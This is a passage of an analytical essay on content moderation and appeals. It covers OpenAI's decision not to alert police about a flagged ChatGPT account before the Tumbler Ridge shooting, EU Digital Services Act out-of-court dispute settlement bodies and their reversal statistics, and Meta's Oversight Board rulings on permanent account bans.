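In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. Staff reviewed the account and the company banned it. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then herself.

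In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that the company had found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for telling the police. She said that OpenAI had since made the criteria more flexible, because a user may not reveal the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would refer the same account today. After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI also found a second account that its system for catching repeat offenders had missed.

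O'Leary said OpenAI had adopted the new criteria "several months ago", which would be before the shooting. Global News asked the company when it had made the change. The date matters because OpenAI could have applied the looser criteria to accounts it had already banned, but it seems not to have done so for this one. In March the minister asked for a similar review, covering every message flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

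Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April, but the company disputes liability. Survivors, victims' families, the province and the school district have brought 41 lawsuits in California. The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. In November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026).

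Outsiders cannot easily judge the review because OpenAI wants the full chat history to stay sealed. The province says this would hide more than 29,000 messages. The judge has set a hearing for 17 December on a request to open the records. OpenAI is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)).

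Even if the employees read every message correctly, they could not find out from a chat whether the user had a gun, but the police could. A company therefore shouldn't need proof that someone will attack before it refers a case, only enough suspicion to justify a police inquiry. In a Florida case, for example, OpenAI reported a man who had written about plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend, and the FBI passed his chats to the local sheriff. The woman said she had left him because of his erratic, jealous and controlling behaviour, and he later pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, according to Telegrafi's *Shkroi në ChatGPT planet për përdhunimin dhe vrasjen e ish-të dashurës*.

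If the threshold for referral were very low, the police would visit the homes of novelists and of people describing violent fantasies they will never act on. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues for openness about how companies decide rather than for more referrals. OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gives no baseline for comparison (Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. The report would be most useful if it gave the number of cases investigated and how often the police found a real threat.

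### Running an investigation

An investigator should preserve the evidence on the day the case opens, before it is routinely deleted. In Joana's case, the evidence includes the posts, the software's scores and version, and the log-in records for both accounts, starting from before the threats. The platform should also ask her about the phone while she can still find the receipt.

The user needs to know what the platform suspects and why. The investigator could fairly ask her, "How did you get this phone?" and give her a deadline she can realistically meet. The platform can tell her that another account used the phone without naming that account's owner. If she doesn't reply, the investigator should try another address and record only that she didn't reply. Michigan's experience shows the danger of treating an unanswered accusation as proof. If a warning could put someone in danger, the investigator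 can postpone the interview, but the platform should still hear from the user before making a ban permanent.

The file should state the standard of proof, which should be higher for more severe sanctions. If no further review is available, the earlier cut-off, a/(a + b), is 0.67 for an ordinary sanction and 0.91 for a permanent ban. The strength of evidence such as a receipt can't be measured that precisely, but these figures suggest that "more likely than not" is too low a standard for a permanent ban. A lower standard can be enough for a brief block while someone checks the phone, or for a referral to the police.

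Someone other than the investigator should decide whether to impose the sanction, because a person who has spent two weeks building a case will find it hard to see its weaknesses. The decision-maker should receive all the evidence, including whatever helps the user, and be able to send the case back for more work. A small organisation can borrow someone from another team. The investigator can still be allowed to drop a weak case, as integrity officers at Australian Catholic University are (*Introducing SAMMS*). Joana's investigator could close the allegation about the phone as soon as the receipt was verified, and would need a second person only if they recommended a ban.

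## Taking a dispute to an outside settlement body

After her platform upholds the suspension, Joana can take the dispute to a settlement body certified under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, probably for free. But the body can judge the hive photograph only if the platform sends it, and platforms often send nothing.

### From the certificate to the ruling

A settlement body applies for certification to the regulator in the country where it is based. Under the Council of the EU's text of the Act, the body must be independent of platforms and users, including financially, and have expertise in the disputes it hears. It may not tie its members' pay to who wins. It must also work online, follow published rules, and settle disputes quickly and at reasonable cost. The regulator can certify a body for up to five years, renew the certificate, or revoke it if the body stops meeting the conditions.

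A certificate is valid across the EU, but the bodies differ in the disputes and languages they handle. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* listed nine bodies in April 2026, and *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reported eleven in September. One new body, Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), hears only disputes about illegal content, so it couldn't help Joana if her platform had relied on its own rule against threats. Austria's body works only in German. Appeals Centre Europe, an Irish non-profit, reviews posts in most EU languages but has no Portuguese form. ADR Center in Italy lists Portuguese among its languages.

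The user alone chooses the settlement body. People can file if the platform restricted their posts or accounts, or if it left up a post they reported. Article 21 covers the platform's original decision as well as unresolved internal complaints, so Joana could have skipped the internal appeal.

Staff at the Appeals Centre first check that the dispute is within scope, then ask the platform for the content. In a suspension, this is the last post that led to it. If the dispute is about a reported post that is still online, staff can open the user's link instead. If the platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision, which is a ruling for the user. Once staff have the content, they decide whether the platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account.

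A review of the last post would suit Joana. If the Centre found that the caption was no threat, it could recommend removing the strike, as it did for a TikTok user in Romania. Without that strike, she would be below the limit. The link to the other account might never come up unless the platform raised it. The Centre doesn't take disputes about hijacked accounts, so someone whose trouble began with one would have to go elsewhere.

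The body has 90 days to rule, or up to 180 in a highly complex case. Its ruling isn't binding, but both sides must engage with the body "in good faith". Article 21 doesn't specify whether this requires the platform to send the body the content or explain why it rejects a ruling. The platform may refuse to take part if a body has already resolved a dispute about the same content on the same grounds.

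### Two reversal rates from the same year

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year covered by its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*, and 12,400 of them were eligible. By the end of March it had decided 10,285. It overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 cases after reviewing the content, upheld it in 1,193, and issued default decisions in the other 7,378.

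The Centre reversed the platforms' decisions in 59% of the 2,907 cases it reviewed. If defaults count as reversals, the rate is 88%. The higher figure is the share of cases that users formally won, but it does not measure the platforms' accuracy, because the Centre never saw the content in most of the cases counted.

The 59% isn't a reliable estimate for the whole caseload either. Whether a case got a review depended largely on what the platform sent, and platforms may find some kinds of case easier to send than others. If the Centre had fully reviewed all 10,285 decisions, it would have reversed between 17% and 88% of them, depending on how often the platforms were right in the default cases. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about posts that nobody outside the platforms has seen.

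The table breaks down the year's disputes by what the user wanted. It omits those about pages and groups, which made up 1% of the total, and the default figures are approximate.

| What the user wanted | Eligible disputes | Reviewed | Reversed on review | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their account back | Over 5,000 | Under 150 | 35% | 5,000 |
| Their own content back | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% | 1,200 |
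| Someone else's content removed | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% | 1,100 |

Nearly three-quarters of the reviewed cases concerned content that a platform had left up, so the 59% figure mostly reflects missed violations. The Centre reversed just under half of the removals and suspensions it reviewed.

Three civil society groups, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, also raised the overall rate considerably. They brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases and won 68% of them. Without those cases, the rate would be about 54%. The Centre explains that such groups often file disputes to gather evidence of a pattern as well as to get particular posts removed, so they may well pick clear examples.

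The Centre disagreed with platforms' removals most often over restricted goods and services, where it reversed 65 of 100. Joana's first two strikes, for supposed adverts for unlicensed medicine, would probably belong in that category. The Centre also reversed 12 of 20 removals for violence and crime. These rates cover only removals that users chose to dispute, so they are weak evidence about the rest.

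### Suspended accounts

Users who wanted an account back were by far the least likely to get a review. Meta faced more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes and sent the relevant content in fewer than 100 of them, or about 2%.

According to Appeals Centre Europe, platforms sometimes say they can't find the content, even when the user has supplied all the details that the Centre and the platforms agreed were necessary. Sometimes they send the profile's short biography instead, which is of little use. Some also argue that Article 21 doesn't cover repeated sharing of possibly violating content. That reading would exclude many suspensions based on strikes, including Joana's. It is hard to reconcile with the text, because Article 21 covers the same suspensions as Article 20 and makes no exception for repeated posts.

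The 35% reversal rate may mean that platforms take more care over suspensions than over removals, or that they find the content more easily when the violation is obvious. There is no way to tell from fewer than 150 cases out of more than 5,000.

If the 35% rate held for the roughly 5,000 suspensions that ended in a default, about 1,750 users would have been wrongly suspended and 3,250 would have broken the rules. Restoring every account would let back in nearly two violators for each innocent user, so platforms have a reasonable basis for not carrying out default decisions automatically. But keeping all the accounts closed would be worse if the suspensions were permanent. On the earlier scale, where a wrongful permanent ban counts as 100 and a missed violation as 10, it would do 175,000 units of harm, compared with 32,500 for restoring them all. Reviewing the cases, at 1 unit each, would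 be much better than either option unless the reviewers were very inaccurate. The platforms could make those reviews possible by sending the posts.

Default decisions prevent a platform from blocking any dispute by staying silent, but the platform still loses little by not responding, because it can ignore the ruling. The user gets a decision that doesn't assess the post. If Joana took hers to court, it would show that the platform had failed to supply the photograph, but not whether the caption was a threat. The Centre hears every week from users who feel let down by this.

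Default decisions have also become more common. They made up 52% of the rulings in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report November 2024 to August 2025* and 72% in the later report, which overlaps with the earlier one by five months. The Centre began accepting suspension disputes only in June 2025, which probably explains much of the rise.

### User Rights and early corrections

User Rights, a settlement body in Berlin, covers TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, LinkedIn and Pinterest. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, analyses User Rights' 2025 results alongside those of four other bodies. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and compliance advice. Both organisations stand to gain if platforms take outside settlement more seriously.

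User Rights received 8,749 cases and declared 4,281 of them (49%) inadmissible. About half of those fell outside Article 21. Even specialists can find it hard to tell which disputes the article covers. Hungary's settlement body, for instance, rejected disputes over accounts suspended after a hack because it found no separate platform decision to challenge.

User Rights rejected the platform's assessment in 72.1% of the cases that received a substantive legal review, while the platform's original decision did not stand in 84.4% of all concluded cases. The higher figure must include cases in which the platform backed down before any ruling, since these made up 35.8% of completed cases and the other 64.2% could not account for the figure alone. It presumably also includes rulings made without seeing the disputed content. Where a platform had restricted content and User Rights expected to receive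 it, 66% of decisions were based on missing information, and nearly all of those favored the user.

The 72.1% is therefore the figure to compare with the Appeals Centre's 59%. The two bodies cover different platforms and receive different mixes of complaints, so the gap doesn't show that User Rights is more lenient.

The early corrections come about because User Rights begins by sending the user's explanation to the platform and inviting it to reconsider. One platform corrected itself in more than half of its cases, and another in about 2%. At the Central European Appeals Hub in Slovakia, platforms corrected themselves in 16 of 165 concluded cases.

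For Joana this might be the most useful part of the procedure, because someone at the platform might finally read about the bees. When a platform backs down this quickly, it may have failed to look properly the first time rather than held a firm view that the user was wrong, or it may have decided that one post isn't worth a dispute. Either way, the user gets the post back without waiting for a ruling, and the platform could often have reached the same result in its internal appeal.

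### Whether platforms carry out the rulings

Eder and colleagues report two outcome measures. The first is the share of cases in which the platform's final treatment of the content matched what User Rights recommended. This was 64.9% overall, but that includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so nothing had to change. The second is the share of cases in which users got what they had asked for.

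| Measure | TikTok | Meta's platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Final result matched User Rights' recommendation | Near 90% | Around 13% |
| User got what they asked for | 69% | Below 7% |

The share of adverse rulings that each company carried out has to be calculated from both rows, not read from the first. If both rows cover the same cases, the gap between them is the share in which User Rights sided with the platform, about 20 percentage points for TikTok and 6 for Meta. In the remaining cases, where the user should have got a remedy, TikTok provided one nearly nine times in ten and Meta fewer than one time in ten.

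The Appeals Centre's first report seems more favourable to Meta. According to Appeals Centre Europe, by the end of August 2025 Meta had implemented around 100 adverse rulings on Facebook and Instagram, about half of those it had responded to. But the Centre had by then ruled against the two platforms about 1,000 times, counting defaults, so Meta had confirmed acting on roughly a tenth. Many of the rulings were only weeks old, and Meta may have acted on some of them later. Still, measuring implementation only among the rulings a platform answers will overstate compliance by a platform that rarely answers.

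TikTok's record also depends on which disputes are counted. The Centre sent Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube more than 1,000 decisions on the three civil society groups' complaints, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. In one group of cases, it ruled that Instagram should remove 20 racist posts about footballers, many of them comparing Black players to monkeys, but several stayed up. Platforms may be more willing to restore a user's own post than to delete another user's, although neither body has published figures that would test this.

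Article 24 requires each platform to publish the share of disputes in which it carried out a body's decision. A regulator can compare that figure with the body's own records. The comparison will be useful only if both sides count defaults the same way. So far, the Appeals Centre doesn't receive consistent information about which rulings platforms have implemented.

### Why platforms hold back

Some of the trouble is technical, because a large platform may keep the post, the strike and the appeal in different systems, which makes it slow to assemble one user's history. Meta gives users a reference number that, in many cases, lets its software find the disputed post and send it to the settlement body. When the Appeals Centre wrote its first report, TikTok had no such number, and its staff were searching by hand. People who reported content on Meta's platforms received the number only after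 Meta had rejected both their report and their internal appeal, which made it harder for them to use their legal right to skip that appeal.

Each new settlement body adds work for platforms. CCIA Europe's *Recommendations on out-of-court dispute settlement bodies* (2024), from a trade association for technology companies, notes that the rules cover platforms of different sizes and business models. A medium-sized platform could face eleven bodies with different forms and secure connections. Austria's body reports that a complicated process for connecting platforms hindered cooperation in about 44% of its admissible cases. Connection difficulties are a less convincing explanation from Meta, which has built a working system for posts but still rarely sends anything about suspended accounts.

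Privacy can be a fair reason for a platform to delay. A removed post may show other people's faces or messages, and the platform is entitled to ask how an outside body will store them. DSA Observatory's *Practical Considerations for Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement (ODS) under Article 21* lists data protection among the matters that need common standards. This reason is stronger for log-in records than for a photograph that the user wants to make public again.

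YouTube sent Appeals Centre Europe no content up to August 2025, so the Centre relied on users' links for 16 of its 29 YouTube decisions and issued default decisions in the other 13. The two have since finalised a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has sent its first content. According to the Centre, YouTube still maintains that comments fall outside the Act, a legal disagreement that an agreement about data will not settle.

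### Paying for each case

Under Article 21, if the user wins, the platform must pay the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, the user doesn't have to reimburse the platform's costs unless the user manifestly acted in bad faith. The body may charge the user no more than a "nominal fee" and the platform no more than the body's own costs.

Sullivan and colleagues argue that these rules reward quantity over quality. They write from the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, an industry association that runs a working group of platforms on the subject, so this is largely the view of the platforms that pay. But their argument draws on a laboratory experiment that Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran in 2018 and 2019, which recreated content moderation as a game. Providers became more accurate when an outside body could review their decisions. In the game, however,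 the body's rulings were binding, and complainants paid a substantial fee that they got back only if they won.

The Act as passed has neither feature. Legislators made the rulings non-binding after experts warned that private bodies would otherwise take over the work of courts. They also made the fee small and optional. A provider that can ignore the outside body has less reason to get its original decisions right. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for or against the current system.

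User fees then disappeared. The Appeals Centre announced a €5 fee but never charged it, and Italy's ADR Center dropped a planned €10 fee. Hungary's body charged about €10 until March 2026, when the regulator that set the fee cut it to zero, officially to remove a barrier for users. Sullivan and colleagues suspect that competition also played a part, since two other bodies accept disputes in Hungarian and users can choose a free one.

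As in the earlier example of an internal appeal, a €10 fee that winners got back would deter few people with a reasonable case. It would be a greater burden on organisations that file in bulk. A group with 1,000 complaints would pay €10,000 up front and lose €3,200 if it won 68% of them, as the three civil society groups did. Those groups won more often than other complainants, so the fee could discourage some of the better complaints. Comparing the share of hopeless complaints in Hungary before and after March 2026 would be one way to check.

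A body paid for each case might also lean towards users, because users choose where to file and a reputation for siding with them will attract more disputes and more fees. Under the Act, members' pay can't depend on the result and the fee can't exceed the cost. These rules remove the profit from any single ruling, although even a non-profit may want to grow. The Appeals Centre has no shareholders and began with a one-off grant from the Oversight Board Trust. It upheld the platform's decision in 41% of the cases it reviewed and in 65% of the suspensions, so it doesn't rule for users whenever it can. A regulator could test for bias more rigorously by giving the same 200 closed cases to several bodies and comparing the results.

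A body would have a much stronger incentive to rule for users if it earned money only when they won. Sullivan and colleagues say that platforms currently bear the costs whatever the outcome. In its launch announcement, Impress Dispute Resolutions says that platforms will pay for decisions "found against them" but does not say who pays for the rest. Regulators should want a clear answer about who pays before renewing any body's certificate.

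The fees also give platforms little reason to cooperate. The Appeals Centre charges them for each dispute it decides, whether by review or by default. Because a default decision takes less work, a fee that closely followed costs would be lower when the platform withheld the content.

Critics still object to private bodies doing the work of courts, even after the scheme was changed to make rulings non-binding. Wimmers (2021), in *The Out-of-court dispute settlement mechanism in the Digital Services Act*, called the draft scheme "a disservice to its own goals". In June 2026 Matthias Kettemann was still speaking on the privatisation of legal protection at a conference in Vienna, according to RTR's *Konferenz der außergerichtlichen Streitbeilegungsstellen nach dem Digital Services Act tagt in Wien* (2026). Defenders usually reply that users can go to court at any time and that most would never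 do so over a single post. That reply is persuasive for Joana's honey pictures, but less so for a political post, where a private body may have to weigh free expression without a judge ever seeing the case.

### Attempts to agree on common rules

Settlement bodies, regulators and platforms met at the Vienna conference to work on uniform procedures. The Appeals Centre describes a parallel process during 2026, also involving the European Commission, that is meant to recommend best practices, including a solution for suspended accounts. On 20 October the Commission held a workshop with regulators and the largest platforms on how those platforms apply Article 21.

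The European Commission then published an outside study, *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, on 13 November. It concluded that the system works but that its effectiveness depends on clearer law, more consistent procedures, better technical connections and good-faith cooperation. It examined problems with eligibility, the exchange of case material, how platforms tell users about the bodies, fees, and the implementation of rulings. It recommended "best-practice convergence", which suggests that the parties hadn't yet settled on common standards. The study doesn't assess whether any of the largest platforms has broken the law, so a user whose platform sends nothing can't cite it as a finding of bad faith.

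Of these problems, users' lack of awareness of the bodies should be the easiest to fix. In August 2025, 36% of respondents to the Appeals Centre's survey had learned of the Centre from a platform. The bodies' network asked TikTok that July to make its information easier to find. TikTok replied that it expected to make changes by the end of the year, but it had not answered a December reminder by the time of the Centre's second report.

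If every suspension notice carried a reference number, Joana would learn that she could go to an outside body, and her platform could no longer say it was unable to find the photograph. The bodies and platforms would still have to agree on what else to send, ideally the full record that an internal reviewer needs.

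## Referring hard cases to a standing board

A standing board decides a few selected cases and also advises on the rules, so it can try to correct the rule or the software for everyone. A settlement body might persuade Joana's platform to restore her account, but the same software would still flag the next beekeeper who replaced a queen. The best-known standing board is Meta's Oversight Board.

The Oversight Board does little to correct individual mistakes. According to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), it received 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than the year before, and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals.

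A ruling can have a much larger effect if it changes how the system works. Suppose a keyword filter wrongly removes 10,000 posts a year. A ruling that gets the keyword deleted would prevent more mistakes in its first year than the Board could correct in 150 years at 65 posts a year. A board's value therefore depends on which cases it picks and on whether the company then changes anything beyond those cases.

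### Problems that one appeal can't fix

Some disputes are about what a rule means, not about the facts. During the 2022 protests in Iran, users posted "marg bar Khamenei", which can mean "death to Khamenei" or, as a political slogan, "down with Khamenei". Another moderator would only have added another opinion about Meta's rule against threats. The Oversight Board decided that protesters were using the phrase as rhetoric, and Meta agreed to allow it in the context of the protests, according to the Board's report on its first five years, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*.

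A board can also expose a fault that affects many users. When a human reviewer at Meta finds that an image breaks the rules, Meta can add it to a bank, and software then removes matching copies. A reviewer wrongly banked a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, so the software removed it whenever someone shared it. An ordinary appeal might restore one user's copy but leave the image in the bank. The Board asked Meta to reassess banked images when many users win appeals over them, and Meta set up a team and a tool to spot spikes in such mistakes.

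Meta can also ask the Board for a policy advisory opinion, which concerns a rule rather than a particular dispute. One opinion dealt with "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", which led to more removals under Meta's rules than any other word. Meta had assumed that anyone who used it about a person on its list of dangerous individuals was praising that person. The Board pointed out that the word has other uses, and advised Meta to allow it unless the post showed signs of violence or praised someone on the list.

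Joana's caption is not a hard case, because anyone who saw the hive would understand it. A board would have little reason to take her case for her sake alone, but it might take it if software often misread innocent uses of "killed".

### From an appeal to a ruling

Meta announced the Oversight Board in 2018, and the Board selected its first cases in October 2020. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust, so if the company dislikes a ruling, it can't take back money it has already committed. Members serve fixed terms, and the Board has its own leadership.

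Users can appeal to the Oversight Board about particular posts, and Meta can refer cases itself, as it did eight times in 2024. In announcements such as *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), the Board says it favours cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies. But it can choose only from the cases it receives, and in 2024 a third of those came from the United States and Canada and 3% from sub-Saharan Africa. This gap probably reflects who has heard of the Board more than where Meta makes mistakes.

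Once the Board selects a case, Meta often reviews the post again. If Meta reverses its decision, the Board can issue a short "summary" decision. Otherwise it issues a standard decision with recommendations, or an expedited one when the matter is urgent. All three types bind Meta, according to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. Of the 65 decisions in 2024, 31 were summary, 32 standard and 2 expedited. In nearly half, then, Meta reversed its original decision after the Board selected the case. The Board doesn't choose cases at random, so this share isn't Meta's overall error rate. But it suggests that many of these disputes needed only one more careful review, which the internal appeal should have provided.

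In a full case, the Board questions Meta and invites public comments. A panel of five members prepares the decision, and a majority of the whole Board must approve it. The members ask whether Meta followed its own rules, then whether the result is compatible with Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects freedom of expression. Under that article, a restriction on speech must rest on a clear and accessible rule, serve a legitimate aim such as protecting someone's safety, and go no further than necessary.

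The covenant was written for governments, and the Board admits that applying it to a company takes "a degree of interpretation and imagination". Using the covenant lets the Board criticise a company's rules, whereas an internal reviewer can usually only apply them.

Meta must carry out the ruling and reply publicly to each recommendation within 60 days, but it may reject the recommendations, as Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results* notes.

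### Meta's two routes to a permanent ban

On 4 June 2026 the Board ruled for the first time on a permanent account ban, in the case of the Instagram account that showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. Its ruling describes two ways Meta permanently disables accounts.

| | Strikes | A single "egregious" violation |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the ban | Repeated violations, with each strike expiring after a year | One very serious violation, such as a genuine threat to someone's life |
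| How Meta decides | The account reaches a set number of standard or severe strikes | Staff assess the case, including the user's behaviour and recent activity |
| Penalties beforehand | A warning, then growing restrictions | None required |

For most rules, Meta doesn't add a strike if the post is more than 90 days old when Meta acts on it. For severe violations, the limit is four years. Facebook users who keep breaking the rules can face longer and longer suspensions. Meta told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for violations and instead stops them from broadcasting live.

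Restricting live broadcasting is a strange penalty for someone who posts threatening pictures. Meta restricted this account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, and each time the owner could still post. Many Instagram users wouldn't notice the penalty, because only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* adds that Meta may also stop recommending an account to other users.

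The rules are also hard to find. A user has to piece them together from two policies and three other pages, and two of those pages contradict each other. One says Meta may block a user from creating content for 30 days after five strikes, and the other says after ten strikes.

### The ruling on the bullseye account

The Oversight Board found that Meta's rule against threats was clear enough and that protecting the journalist was a legitimate aim. It considered a permanent ban the least intrusive way to protect her because the threats were severe and earlier penalties had little effect. The owner wasn't a public figure, and neither bullseye post added anything to public debate that might have justified leaving it up.

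The journalist told the Board that the man had a history of violence and had stalked her offline. Meta might not have known this when he posted the threats, but its staff could have asked her when she complained. Meta didn't report him to the police, and told the Board that this was only because she had already done so by the time Meta reviewed the posts.

The Board heard from Meta, which had banned the account's owner, and from the woman he had threatened. It received no statement from the owner because Meta had referred the case and he had not appealed. His posts were so plain that a statement probably wouldn't have changed the result. The procedure is a much less satisfactory model for other account cases, since under it Joana could not have shown the Board her receipt for the phone.

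The Board objected that the journalist got action only through her contacts at Meta. It also argued that the delay was unfair to the owner, who might have corrected his behaviour if Meta had acted sooner. This second argument is not very convincing. In the same ruling, the Board counted his many strikes as evidence that he did not intend to change, so one more warning would probably have made little difference.

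A stronger complaint is that Meta has no middle penalty. For an egregious violation, it must either ban the user permanently or wait for strikes to add up. The Board suggested a long but temporary suspension where there are mitigating factors, and a read-only period for lesser violations. A temporary suspension needs weaker evidence than a permanent ban, so Meta could act on a credible threat before it was sure. It would not have helped this journalist until someone at Meta looked at the posts.

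The Board also thought that "user behavior and recent activity" gave staff so little guidance that two reviewers could reach opposite results on the same account. It wanted a more detailed framework that still left room for judgment, since a rigid list might cover written threats but miss a bullseye drawn over a photograph.

Most of the more than 750 eligible public comments came from users who said they had lost their own accounts unfairly or without understanding why. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others blamed hackers. Some had opened a new account to pay for customer support, but Meta disabled that one too because banned users may not create accounts.

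These accounts are unverified and come from people with a grievance, so they can't establish how often Meta gets bans wrong. They were also of limited use in deciding the case. SMEX, a digital rights group that submitted a comment, says the call for comments gave it too few facts to judge whether Meta had followed its own rules.

### Principles without a reply

The Board attached principles for Meta and other companies. Users should be able to find the rules on bans, see their record of violations after losing access, and give written reasons when they appeal. Companies should publish how many accounts they ban by each route. The Board said that repeating the same automated process on appeal is not an effective remedy, and that people should review borderline cases first.

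According to SMEX, the Board recommended in October 2025 that reviewers not hear appeals against their own decisions, a safeguard that the Digital Services Act does not include.

The Board also wants companies to share information about accounts that make credible threats. This could help someone whose stalker moves to another platform, but it could spread a false accusation. If Joana's platform told others that she had threatened someone, she might lose several accounts because of one caption about bees. The Board asks companies to exchange advice on how to tell rhetoric from real threats, but does not propose a way to withdraw a false alert.

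The Board issued principles rather than formal recommendations because it regarded the case as a pilot, and it expects to make recommendations in later account cases. Meta has to reply publicly to a recommendation within 60 days but doesn't have to reply to a principle. The binding part of the ruling upheld a ban already in force, so the decision didn't oblige Meta to do anything.

SMEX calls the Board's points "recommendations" and says the Board's decisions may not be binding. Both descriptions blur the distinction between recommendations and rulings on individual cases, which do bind Meta.

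Before the ruling, Meta wrote on its page about the Oversight Board case that it found the case difficult because safety, voice and dignity were in tension, and it promised to implement the decision. After the ruling, Engadget wrote that it was unclear whether Meta planned any substantial changes to its policies.

### A second ban, also referred by Meta

On 2 December 2026 the Oversight Board announced another account case. In February, Meta had disabled an Instagram account because of its name and profile picture, the only content it had posted. The name included a racial slur, and the picture showed Romania's wartime dictator and leaders of the Iron Guard, a 20th-century Romanian fascist movement.

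According to the announcement, Meta referred this case to the Board and the user never appealed. Yet the Board labels it a "User Appeal", and its reference number ends in "UA", whereas those in the bullseye case end in "MR". The label is probably a clerical error, and citing it as evidence that banned users can now go to the Board themselves would be misleading.

The case raises the question of whether a profile picture should count as a statement of what an account is for. If someone had shared the picture as an ordinary post, Meta would have removed it as a violation of its content rules. Because it was a profile picture, Meta took it as evidence of the account's purpose. That inference is reasonable here, since the account's name also contained a slur, but it would be weaker for a history teacher who used the same photograph with no slur in the name.

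Neither case tests what most of the commenters complained about, because people, not software, imposed both bans and neither owner asked the Board for help. Meta's staff banned the first account after the journalist complained, and a human reviewer acted against the second after two users reported it. Meta chose both cases, and it is unlikely to start with bans that would be embarrassing to defend.

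The Board would learn more from a random sample of bans that users had already contested with Meta. If it examined 50 and found 15 wrong, it could estimate that 30% of contested bans were wrong, give or take about 13 percentage points. Even this rough estimate would show whether wrongful bans were rare or common among those contested.

### Counting the recommendations Meta carried out

By August 2025 the Board had made 317 recommendations. The table gives the Board's own assessment of what had become of them, not Meta's.

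| Status in August 2025 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done the work, or already did it, without publishing proof | 47 |
| Meta declined, in some cases after studying feasibility | 46 |
| Meta left out or reframed the recommendation | 26 |

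The annual report's headline figure is that 74% of recommendations are implemented, in progress or work that Meta says it already does. In its five-year report, the Oversight Board makes the much stronger claim that Meta "has implemented 75%" of them. The table shows that Meta had demonstrably carried out 19% in full and 34% at least in part. The figures also don't quite reconcile, because the first four rows come to 77% and all the rows add up to 315. Some of the unproven work may well be real, and the Board deserves credit for demanding evidence and publishing the result.

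Meta, which counts differently, had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). In an appendix, Meta gives updates on 89 of them. It lists 21 as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long-term work, and plans no further updates on the other two.

"Complete" often means that Meta has stopped working on a recommendation. Meta chose to implement at least six of the 21 only in part. In one, the Board asked for the number of account restrictions by region and country. Meta pointed to its reports on EU countries and closed the matter. In another, the Board wanted a survey showing that at least 75% of researchers could do their work with Meta's new data library. Meta described improvements to the library but reported no such survey and said it would provide no further updates.

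### What changed for users

Even a third of the Board's recommendations could matter more than all its individual rulings. After one recommendation, Meta began letting people avoid a strike for a first, less serious violation by completing a short educational exercise. Nearly 3 million users started it during three months in early 2025 and more than 80% finished, so at least 2.3 million people avoided a strike. The Board issued 65 decisions in all of the previous year. With a similar exercise on Joana's platform, her first false strike might never have counted, in which case the third would not have closed her account.

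However, Meta lets users choose between appealing and doing the exercise, and an innocent user may choose the exercise because it is quicker. Nobody then finds out that the software was wrong. Meta could check for such errors by reviewing a sample of posts by users who chose the exercise.

Other evidence is harder to interpret. After Meta relaxed its rule on "shaheed", the Board's data team found a 19.5% increase in daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views. Posts with the Iranian slogan rose by 29% on Instagram across the same pages, groups and accounts. People may have posted more because Meta stopped removing their posts, or because of events in the news. The Board reports no comparison group that would separate these explanations. Figures for how many posts Meta had wrongly removed before and after each change would help.

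The results for breast cancer posts come closer to a useful measure. The Board complained in 2021 that software was removing pictures that showed symptoms, even when text on the image made the purpose clear. Meta introduced a new classifier, which over 28 days in 2023 sent an extra 1,000 such posts to human reviewers instead of removing them. The Board doesn't say how many the reviewers left up.

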